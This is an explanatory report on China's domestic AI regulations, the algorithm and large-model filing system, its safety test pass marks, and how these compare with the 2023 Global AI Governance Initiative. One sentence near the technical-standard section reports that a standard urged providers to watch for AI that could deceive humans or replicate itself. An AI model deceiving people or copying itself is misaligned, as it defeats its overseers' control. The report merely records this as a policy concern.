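# China's domestic AI rules and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

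## The Initiative and the three rules that preceded it

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short Chinese policy statement on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of governments taking part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* points out that the announcement came a day after the United States tightened its curbs on advanced chips and about two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit.

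The Initiative makes eleven suggestions, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sorted under development, security and governance in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). They include equal rights for all countries to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty, testing based on risk, and protection of personal data. The Initiative also calls for a bigger say for developing countries and supports talks within the United Nations on a new international institution for AI.

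The Initiative is not binding on any country, including China. The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), introduces its points with "we would like to suggest the following", and it has no signatories, deadlines or penalties. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent it to the Secretary-General five days after the speech. In his covering note, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang offers the text "for your reference" and asks the UN to circulate it under five agenda items, including one on the biological weapons convention. The UN did so on 30 October, as document A/78/565. It routinely circulates documents for member states without a vote.

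At home, China already had rules with legal force.

### Three departmental rules and one regulator

| Rule | Draft | Issued | In force | Issuing bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation provisions | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC); State Administration for Market Regulation; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology |
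| Deep synthesis provisions | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security |
| Generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 (published 13 July) | 15 August 2023 | CAC; National Development and Reform Commission; Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration |

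The CAC, listed first in every row, is China's internet regulator. It was created in 2014 and belongs to both the Communist Party and the government. Its central task is controlling online content. The CAC issued all three drafts alone, and other ministries co-signed only the final texts. Signing gave them a stake in enforcement.

All three are departmental rules, which a central ministry or agency can issue without going to the legislature. They rank third among national instruments, below laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee and administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, China Daily's English text), the President signs the order that promulgates a law and the Premier signs the order for an administrative regulation. The recommendation provisions carry the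 names of four agency heads. Under Article 2 of those provisions, any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

Companies must follow these rules despite their low legal rank, which makes them quick to write and easy to replace. The CAC has used both advantages. China had no general AI law when Xi spoke in October 2023, though the State Council had announced that June that it would start preparing a draft.

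### News feeds and delivery workers

The first rule grew out of a dispute over Toutiao ("Headlines"), a news app launched in 2012 by ByteDance, later the maker of TikTok. Toutiao used software to choose stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December of that year ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was not a media company, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to instil values in its users. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal on 23 December. In September 2017 its website ran three articles on consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms. The first was headlined "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content".

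The CAC's Beijing branch then summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently shut down another ByteDance app. Matt Sheehan reconstructs this history in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Toutiao also drew ordinary complaints about vulgar material, copyright and dubious medical advertising, but Sheehan thinks the main issue was responsibility, because an algorithm now decided which stories to feature, whereas before the party had always been able to find the person who decided.

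The resulting provisions cover much more than news. They apply to five types of algorithm that supply information to users in mainland China: those that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches, or dispatch and schedule. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in them.

Work scheduling has little to do with the CAC's usual concerns, and the push to regulate it came from outside the agency. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation of the algorithms used by Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98 percent of the food-delivery market. The algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet them, and some died. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists and set off a public outcry that state media soon joined.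 In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, and in August the CAC's draft included a clause on the same subject. People who had advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason for the clause.

The worker clause was already in the draft, although Sheehan's paper at one point lists it among the changes between the draft and the final version. It appears as Article 17 in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), with a general duty to ensure workers' rights and interests. The final Article 20 added explicit mention of pay and rest. The magazine article therefore influenced the rule before public consultation began, which if anything strengthens Sheehan's point about its reach.

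The draft already forbade using algorithms for "improper competition", in a list of other abuses. The final version added a separate article on the subject that also names monopolistic conduct, because the market regulator, which enforces antitrust law, had become a co-signatory.

### Face swaps

In February 2019 an internet user nicknamed "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which one well-known actress's face replaced another's. The clip went viral, and within two days its maker had taken it down and apologised. By April, legislators had announced an amendment to the civil code against faking a person's likeness. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release and drew criticism for its privacy risks. The CAC responded in November with a hurried rule on online audio and video that required labels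 on fabricated material but was vague about what it covered.

A more thorough rule took three more years. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of internet problems to address through legislation. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had spent the previous years making itself the regulator for both.

By the time the draft came out, the term "deep synthesis" had replaced "deepfake". It came from Tencent, which owns WeChat and a large games and video business, and had much to lose from a crackdown on synthetic media. In a May 2020 report, Tencent's research institute argued that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative. State media had never used the phrase before, and how it got from the report into a regulation is unknown. Regulators had been worried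 about face-swapping, but the report described a whole industry, so the rules may have ended up broader than Tencent wanted. The definition in AGORA's English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) covers speech, music, images, virtual scenes and text, including "question-and-answer dialogues".

### ChatGPT and the softened draft

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners signed the deep synthesis provisions. On paper those provisions already covered chatbots, but the CAC decided it needed a third rule. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, it did so because labels are a sensible remedy for a faked video but do much less about the text of a general-purpose language model, and because the provisions applied only to services delivered over the internet. In Xinhua's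 *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023), a CAC official listed the problems as fake information, the misuse of personal information and data security.

The April 2023 draft was strict. It required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially insurmountable hurdle because language models regularly produce false statements. Chinese companies and scholars debated the draft in public, and the July text was noticeably milder. The changes are easiest to see by comparing AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

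The largest change was to the scope. Article 2 of the draft applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services. The final Article 2 covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, and expressly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

The final text also relaxed the duty of accuracy. Under the draft, generated content had to be "true and accurate", and providers had to be able to ensure the accuracy of their training data. The final version requires "effective measures" to improve the accuracy of both. A provider whose chatbot invented a fact would have broken the draft rule, but under the final rule, compliance depends on whether the provider made a reasonable effort.

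The draft generative AI measures gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat an unlawful output. The final Article 14 still lists retraining among the remedies but sets no deadline. The final version also dropped the draft's fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (very roughly $1,400 to $14,000), although penalties under other laws still apply. By contrast, the top fine in the recommendation provisions had risen two years earlier, from 30,000 yuan in the draft to 100,000 in the final version.

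The final text softened the draft only partly. Article 14 names "stopping generation" as one of the measures a provider must take on discovering illegal content, and it adds a duty to report to the authorities that was not in the draft. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write instead that the final text deleted the duty to stop generating such content. The final text did drop the draft's real-name requirement for users, but the deep synthesis provisions, which cover chatbots, also contain a real-name requirement. The final text kept the political limits on content and the obligations to file algorithms and assess security for services that could influence public opinion.

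Duan and colleagues connect the new leniency with industry feedback and with Chinese firms' difficulty in getting advanced chips. This is plausible, since the final text adds the law on scientific and technological progress to its legal basis and includes new passages on shared computing resources and domestic chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China approved the final text on 23 May, only six weeks after publishing the draft, according to the order in its Chinese text of the measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

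### Who made the rules

Sheehan concludes that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did more to shape these rules than the top leadership did. Xi set broad priorities, such as a 2018 call for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and no regulator would have contradicted them. But state media did not describe him as directing the rules, although they often describe him that way in other fields. The CAC's own staff had limited legal and technical expertise in AI, and a single regulation could involve consulting more than a hundred outside experts, some of whom drafted parts of the text.

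Sheehan has good evidence for the origins of particular clauses, tracing the worker protections from sociology papers to a magazine to a regulation, and the term "deep synthesis" from Tencent to the CAC. There is less evidence about the drafting itself, most of which happened in private, and Sheehan traces only the first two rules in detail. By Sheehan's account, Party anxiety about online content started the process, and outsiders mostly added to a structure whose purpose they had not chosen. Not every outsider was welcome, and police detained leaders of delivery workers' strikes in the same years that officials were writing protections for those workers.

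In the 2023 paper, Sheehan calls global leadership in AI governance a "nice-to-have" for Beijing and not a significant driver of the rules. The choice of subjects supports this. Recommendation algorithms were a minor topic in international debates on AI, and hardly anyone outside China had heard of deep synthesis. Chinese policy analysts had also hoped that the European Union would finish its AI Act first, so that they could learn from it. On this account, China wrote the three rules to address domestic problems, not to serve as a model for other countries.

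Xi announced the Initiative at a diplomatic summit, but the same regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), was also involved. The CAC released the text, and the Ministry of Commerce credited the CAC's website when it reprinted the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* reports that Gao Lin, the head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, presented the Initiative to foreign journalists in November 2023. In Sheehan's judgement, the same bureau appears to have drafted the April version of the generative AI measures.

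Presenting the text suggests a role in writing it but does not prove one. The Foreign Ministry's remarks of 18 October tie the Initiative to Xi's earlier diplomatic initiatives on development, security and civilisation, and mention none of the three rules. The Initiative was issued two months after the third rule took effect, so it could have drawn on all three, and the CAC's involvement makes this more likely. Judging whether it did requires knowing how the domestic system works and how much of it reappears in the Initiative's clauses.

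## How the algorithm registry and security assessments work

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou, here called Heron, has trained a language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public. Heron's obligations depend first on whether the chatbot has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capability", the test for who must file under all three rules. None of the rules defines the phrase, but Heron must file because in practice it covers every public-facing AI service in China, according to Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. That includes chatbots, image generators and models that outside developers reach through a programming interface, even if the developer is foreign.

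### Filing the algorithm

Articles 23 to 28 of the recommendation provisions, which Toner and colleagues translated, set out the basic procedure. Under Article 23, regulators grade services by their influence on public opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of the data and degree of interference in what users do. Under Article 24, Heron has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the form and field of its service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public.

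The central or provincial office of the CAC then has 30 working days to decide. Article 25 requires it to accept the filing if the papers are complete, issue a number and publish the entry. It refuses incomplete filings and gives its reasons, and the article lists no other ground for refusal. Heron must display the number in its app, report any change to the filed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

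The security assessment is a separate duty. Article 27 requires Heron to assess its own service, and Article 28 allows officials to assess it too and set a deadline for fixing any problems they find. Heron must also keep network logs and give the officials technical help.

The penalties are light. If Heron fails to file, Article 31 calls for a warning and an order to file. Regulators suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. Article 33 sets the same fine for serious cases of filing with false documents, and the company also loses its filing. Article 32 leaves penalties for skipping the security assessment to other laws, so this fine does not apply.

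The deep synthesis provisions reuse this procedure and add stronger enforcement. Article 19, in AGORA's text, extends the filing duty to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu has therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for the consumer app and once for business customers. Article 20 requires a security assessment whenever a provider adds a product or function that could influence public opinion. Under Article 13, app stores must check a service's filing and assessment and reject or remove apps that break the rules. For a company like Heron, exclusion from the app stores would cost far more than the fine. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app.

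Article 17 of the generative AI measures adds almost nothing to the procedure. In AGORA's text, its single sentence requires a security assessment and a filing under the recommendation provisions. Article 19 does give inspectors more to ask about, since Heron has to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

In practice, Heron has to go through a second procedure before launching its chatbot, even though the rules as written would let it launch first and file within ten working days, as a video app would.

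### The large-model filing

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the most detailed account of this second procedure. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reviewed official documents and interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, all of whom had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers described a "dual registration system", in which the original algorithm filing is largely a formality and the large-model filing is much harder. Regulators do not use the latter term themselves. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

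Heron would normally file its algorithm first. Either the CAC would then ask for the large-model filing or Heron would apply for it; the accounts conflict on this. Heron would submit five attachments:

- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement for users
- the rules its staff follow when labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a bank of test questions

Heron would also create accounts for the provincial CAC to test the chatbot. Some lawyers said the CAC passes this work to outside agencies. Nobody has published the questions officials ask, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the main concern. If the answers were unsatisfactory, Heron would have to fine-tune the model and submit it again, possibly several times.

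One of the lawyers said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. This process can take a long time, however. The government publishes only successful filings, so the number of companies that gave up is unknown. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had completed the filing. That is not a pass rate, because 60 of the models were developed by research institutions that may never have planned to release them.

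Heron could avoid most of this by building its chatbot on another company's filed model. Local CAC offices then only register the application, which Pi and colleagues describe as record-keeping without a substantive review. Registration still comes before launch. The Beijing office's notice of 19 November 2026, *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）*, lists 106 newly registered services and states that registration allows such applications to go online.

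### The technical standard

Heron's self-assessment follows a technical standard with numerical pass marks. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the first version in February 2024 as document TC260-003. AGORA's English text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power. Nine concern discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

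| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the minimum sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, manual check | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks | 160 |
| Training data, software check | 10% of all data | 98% free of the listed risks | 2% of the sample |
| Chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks | 100 |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
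| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Under TC260-003, Heron tests the chatbot's answers three times, once each with human reviewers, keywords and a classification model, and at least 90 percent of answers must pass each time. The pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a filter that catches bad answers before they reach the user does not improve the score.

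Suppose Heron has ten million items of training data. Its reviewers find 130 bad items in a sample of 4,000, a pass rate of 96.75 percent. The software check covers a million items and allows up to 20,000 bad ones. Of 1,000 answers, 88 contain a listed risk, so the model passes that test with 91.2 percent. But it refuses only 279 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 93 percent, which is six fewer than the 285 required.

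Heron then trains the model to be more cautious. It now refuses 290 of those 300 questions, or 96.7 percent, but it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7 percent, which is too many. Heron has to train the model again. It cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, because the questions a model must answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

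A model can fall short of these pass marks and still pass by chance. One that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time would pass a random sample of 1,000 about one time in six. More important, Heron writes the questions itself. The standard requires banks of at least 2,000 questions for testing answers and 500 for each kind of refusal test, and the questions must cover the listed risks, but a company can still choose easy ones. The main check on this is the officials' own testing through the accounts. The company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part must all sign the report.

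Missing a pass mark does not automatically end the application either. TC260-003 allows a report to conclude that a service meets the requirements only "partially", provided the company explains the shortfall and how it plans to correct it. Officials decide whether that is good enough.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its figures are the same as in 2024, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Only the 90 percent mark for answers and the 5 percent limit on illegal and unhealthy material in a data source are in the main text. The other pass marks and the sample sizes are in an appendix "for reference". GB/T denotes a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues call this one the de facto benchmark for the large-model filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which face the test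 themselves, were among the organisations that drafted the standard.

TC260-003 had also urged providers to watch for AI that could deceive humans, replicate itself or help create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these abilities, and neither version lists them among its 31 risks.

### What the company files and what the public sees

The CAC published its first 30 registry entries in August 2022. One describes the "hot search" list on Weibo, China's largest microblogging site. According to the entry, the algorithm adds a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". The entry does not give the coefficient's value or explain how Weibo measures popularity. Sheehan and Du (2022) comment in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that an outsider could more or less have guessed this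 description.

Sheehan and Du used screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out what companies file. A company has to name each open-source and self-built data set behind the algorithm, give its source and state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information. It also uploads its security self-assessment. They found no sign that companies hand over the code or give officials direct access to the algorithm.

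Pi and colleagues add that companies report monthly active users, protections for young people and how users reach each algorithmic function in an app. The self-assessment has seven templates for different types of algorithm. The public can see the names of the algorithm, company and product, the algorithm's category and purpose, and the filing number.

Until recently, the public entries were hard to search. When Pi and colleagues did their research in late 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released them in batches of Word documents that readers had to compile themselves. On 9 November 2026, the CAC replaced its old algorithm filing system with a single system for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain. Anyone can now search by company, filing name or number, though officials still see far more than the public does.

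### Who is in the registry

In a study presented at FAccT 2026, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Pi and colleagues compared China's and Britain's algorithm registries on five points, from legal basis to disclosure. They read each country's laws, official guidance and filing templates, and analysed the published entries. By November 2025, China's registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities. Generative AI services made up 67.3 percent of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20 percent. Recommendation algorithms, the registry's original subject, are now a small minority.

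About three-quarters of the entities had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had filed the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23. These rankings depend on how one counts companies. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 66 filings for Alibaba and its affiliate Ant in April 2025, but it grouped subsidiaries with their parent companies and also included large-model filings. Alibaba is not in Pi and colleagues' top five, presumably because its subsidiaries file separately. Local subsidies may also have raised the totals, since Shenzhen has offered up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm.

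Chinese officials receive detailed information about private companies' algorithms and publish little of it. Britain's register has almost the opposite purpose, which is to publish information about algorithms that public bodies use. Central government departments have had to publish detailed records of theirs since February 2024, and by 2025 the register held about 80 records. Nobody reviews an entry before publication, and a department that fails to register a tool faces no formal penalty. In the record for a tool that predicts domestic abuse, police listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Three years later they had not added the assessment. Pi and colleagues did not try to judge whether the Chinese or British system works better.

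The CAC counts large-model filings separately. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed a filing and local offices had registered 435 applications built on filed models, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, lists totals of 1,245 filings and 955 registrations as of 31 October. Over those ten months, registrations grew by 520 and filings by 497, so new services now use registration, the lighter procedure, more often than filing.

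### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

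The wording of the rules supports Zhang. A company files after launch, and the CAC can refuse only incomplete papers. When the drafters wanted to require a permit, they wrote that in, as in Article 13 of the recommendation provisions, which requires one for online news services. But for public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts to Bit Wise support Sheehan, since officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline. Zhang's description fits the ordinary algorithm filing and, more loosely, the registration of applications built on filed models. For Heron, which has its own model and a public chatbot, the large-model filing is effectively a licence. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing, which would make it hard for Heron to contest a delay.

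It is less clear how well officials can judge what they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their algorithms to the CAC. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting full reviews to high-risk models. Pi and colleagues, who worked from public documents, could not observe how officials verify technical submissions or whether they have the capacity to.

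This weakness probably matters less for checking a chatbot's answers about politics, which an official with a test account can read without understanding the model. Checking whether Heron described ten million items of training data truthfully is much harder. Sheehan and Du also think even a crude registry is useful to the CAC, because it shows officials what they do not know and gives them a basis for demanding more information.

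### Extensions since 2025

The CAC has since used the filing system for new kinds of service. In 2025 it added the duty to label AI-generated content to existing filing procedures. In July 2026 it announced filings for seven AI services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence, in a notice that its Beijing office republished as *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*. A model on a phone can answer without contacting a server where the provider could filter its output, so the 2025 standard requires a security module on the device. The module must have logs it can upload and a keyword library that updates whenever the phone is online.

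In December 2025 the CAC turned to AI companions, publishing draft measures on "anthropomorphic" services, in which AI imitates a human in conversation. Pi and colleagues note that the draft again stressed registration. The final measures took effect in July 2026, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin on AI law from the law firm Merits & Tree. The CAC's November notice lists one human-like interactive service among the 133 filings completed in September and October. If Heron gave its chatbot the personality of a friend, it would also have to follow these measures.

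According to the same bulletin, the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. That is several times the number of services with a large-model filing or a registration, which suggests that many AI products reach users without either.

China has also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that the amendments add dedicated provisions on AI compliance and extend the law's reach further beyond China's borders. AI is now covered by a national law, which ranks two levels above departmental rules. The filing system still depends on those rules, and the CAC's November notice cites the generative AI measures as its basis. That could change if China passes a general AI law, which its planning agency said in July 2026 it would speed up.

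## Comparing the Initiative with the domestic rules

Some of these texts are closer in Chinese than in English translation. The official English version of the Initiative has "tiered and category-based management", Toner and colleagues' translation of the recommendation provisions has "graded and categorized management", and AGORA's version of the generative AI measures has "graded management by category". The three phrases use almost the same words in Chinese.

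The grades below are therefore based on the Chinese texts, including the Foreign Ministry's Chinese version of the Initiative. "Shared wording" means the same distinctive phrase, allowing for a different word order or one changed word. "Shared idea" means a similar concern in different words.

| Point in the Initiative | Recommendation provisions | Deep synthesis provisions | Generative AI measures | Match |
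| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight to development and security | – | – | Art. 3 | Shared wording |
| Human wellbeing as the goal; help with climate change | – | – | – | None |
| Respect for other countries' laws and jurisdiction | – | – | Art. 20 | Shared idea |
| No manipulation of opinion or disinformation | Arts. 13, 14 | Arts. 6, 11 | Art. 4(1) | Shared idea |
| "AI for good" | Art. 6 | Art. 4 | Art. 5 | Shared wording |
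| Prudent military use | – | – | – | None |
| Equality and mutual benefit between countries | – | – | Art. 6 | Shared wording |
| Open source; no technology barriers or exclusive groups | – | – | – | None |
| Testing by level of risk | Arts. 27, 28 | Arts. 15, 20 | Art. 17 | Shared idea |
| Agile governance | – | – | – | None |
| Tiered and category-based management | Art. 23 | – | Arts. 3, 16 | Shared wording |
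| Authentic and accurate data | – | – | Art. 7(4) | Shared wording |
| AI always under human control | – | – | – | None |
| AI that can be reviewed, monitored and traced | – | Arts. 16–18 | Art. 12 | Shared idea |
| Protection of personal data | Art. 7 | Art. 14 | Arts. 7(3), 11 | Shared idea |
| Non-discrimination | Art. 21 (prices only) | – | Art. 4(2) | Shared wording |
| Ethics review | Art. 7 | Art. 7 | – | Shared wording |
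| International consensus on governance | – | – | Art. 6 | Shared idea |
| AI tools for governing AI | – | Art. 10 | – | Shared idea |
| A voice for developing countries; a UN body | – | – | – | None |

Six of the seven shared phrases appear in the generative AI measures, which came out three months before the Initiative. Three of those six are slogans and give little evidence of where the Initiative's wording came from. "Equality and mutual benefit" has been a formula of Chinese diplomacy since the 1950s. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 already gave equal weight to security and digital development. All three rules urge companies to steer their services "towards the good" (*xiangshan*). The Initiative's "AI for good" uses the same word, but Chinese officials use it for technology of every kind.

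### Tiers, data and tracing

The Initiative's phrase for tiered management is *fenlei fenji guanli*, management by type and by tier. None of the domestic rules contains that exact phrase. Article 23 of the recommendation provisions puts the tiers first, as *fenji fenlei guanli*. Article 3 of the generative AI measures has the same order as the Initiative but ends in *jianguan* (supervision), according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's Chinese text. Officials also refer to types and tiers in other contexts, such as the release of public data in Article 6 of the same measures.

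The Initiative and the domestic rules differ more in content than in wording. The domestic rules grade services starting with their influence on public opinion, while the Initiative refers to "AI risk levels" without specifying which risks count.

The Initiative matches the domestic rules more closely on data. Article 7(4) of the generative AI measures requires providers to improve the authenticity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, and the Initiative calls for the first two, in the same order. However, its call covers everyone who researches and develops AI, a wide scope found in the April 2023 draft of the measures but not in the final version.

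Labelling is the closest domestic duty to the Initiative's call for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". Articles 16 and 17 of the deep synthesis provisions require providers to mark their services' output, keep logs, and conspicuously label anything that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face. Article 18 forbids anyone from removing the labels. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, added detailed labelling requirements.

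Suppose Heron's chatbot makes a picture. Heron must put a visible label on it and write hidden data into the file, including Heron's name or code and a reference number. When a user posts the picture, the platform must check for the hidden data and, if it finds them, tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If the data are missing but the user declares the picture to be synthetic, the platform must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform detects traces of AI, it must tell viewers that the picture is suspected synthetic content. In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code to the file. A user may ask Heron for a copy without the visible label, but Heron must then keep the logs for at least six months.

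In a statement carried by zgm.cn (2025), a CAC official described labels as a means of "supervision and tracing", which is close to the Initiative's wording. But labels are for tracing content, while the Initiative's phrase is about the technology, so a company could label every picture correctly and still be unable to explain how its model works.

The three rules have no real counterpart to the Initiative's principle of human control. The nearest provisions let users switch off recommendations or require human intervention in what a site displays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores how far different legal systems regulate each part of an AI system. It gives the Chinese regime 3 for source data, models and outputs, but 0 for agents, which act on a user's behalf.

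### Public opinion and foreign jurisdiction

Sheehan observes that information control is a central goal of all three rules. Article 14 of the recommendation provisions forbids companies from faking likes, suppressing information, rigging search rankings or otherwise using algorithms to influence online opinion. Article 11 of the deep synthesis provisions requires companies to refute rumours made with their tools and report them to the authorities.

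The Initiative also opposes manipulating public opinion and spreading disinformation, but it treats them as ways for outsiders to interfere in another country's affairs. Unlike the Initiative, Article 11 of the domestic recommendation provisions also requires platforms to fill front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows with material that reflects "mainstream value orientations". Domestic law therefore requires companies to help the state steer public opinion, while barring them from steering it on their own account.

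The Initiative's sentence on sovereignty is stronger in Chinese than in English. In the official English version, those who provide AI to other countries should respect their sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". The Chinese version adds that providers should accept the jurisdiction of other countries' laws (*jieshou taguo falü guanxia*). A company can promise to obey a country's laws and still dispute that the country's regulators or courts have any power over it. The Chinese wording rules out that argument, both for an American company in China and for a Chinese company abroad.

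Article 20 of the generative AI measures applies the same principle to services entering China. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice could mean blocking it.

The English translation of the clause's next sentence also omits a key word. The Chinese text opposes using *advantages* in AI technology to manipulate opinion, which points to countries with a technological lead, while the English mentions only "using AI technologies".

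### Personal data, ethics and discrimination

The Initiative covers personal data in much less detail than the domestic rules. It opposes theft, tampering, leaking and other illegal collection or use, and suggests that countries "gradually" improve their laws. The generative AI measures also restrict what a provider does with its own users' data. Under Article 7, Heron needs consent or another legal basis to train on personal information. Under Article 11, it may not collect more than it needs, and it must handle requests to see, correct or delete data. Under Article 14 of the deep synthesis provisions, a provider of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt its users to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent.

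Article 7 of both older rules lists ethics review among the internal systems that companies must set up. Neither rule specifies who should conduct the review or what it should examine. The requirement is part of a wider policy on science. According to slides from TU Wien, it stems from an opinion that the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2022, after publishing a consultation draft in July 2021. The government has since issued trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, and in April 2026 it released measures specifically for AI.

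The domestic rules have been less consistent about discrimination. The 2021 draft of the recommendation provisions prohibited "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels a platform uses to sort its users. The final Article 10 omits this prohibition, as noted in Toner and colleagues' translation, and forbids only tags based on unlawful or harmful keywords. Article 21 still bars companies from using a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. A broad duty came only with Article 4(2) of the generative AI measures, which covers discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. The Initiative names four of these eight grounds.

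### What each side leaves out

The Initiative does not mention an algorithm registry. It proposes testing based on risk but does not say who should test, or whether a company must wait for the result before launching. It also omits the real-name checks that Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions requires before a user can publish anything.

The Initiative also omits "core socialist values", referring instead to "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom". Democracy, freedom and justice are also on the party's official list of core socialist values, so the bigger difference is that Article 4(1) of the generative AI measures follows the phrase with a list of prohibited content, including incitement to overturn the socialist system and content that harms the nation's image.

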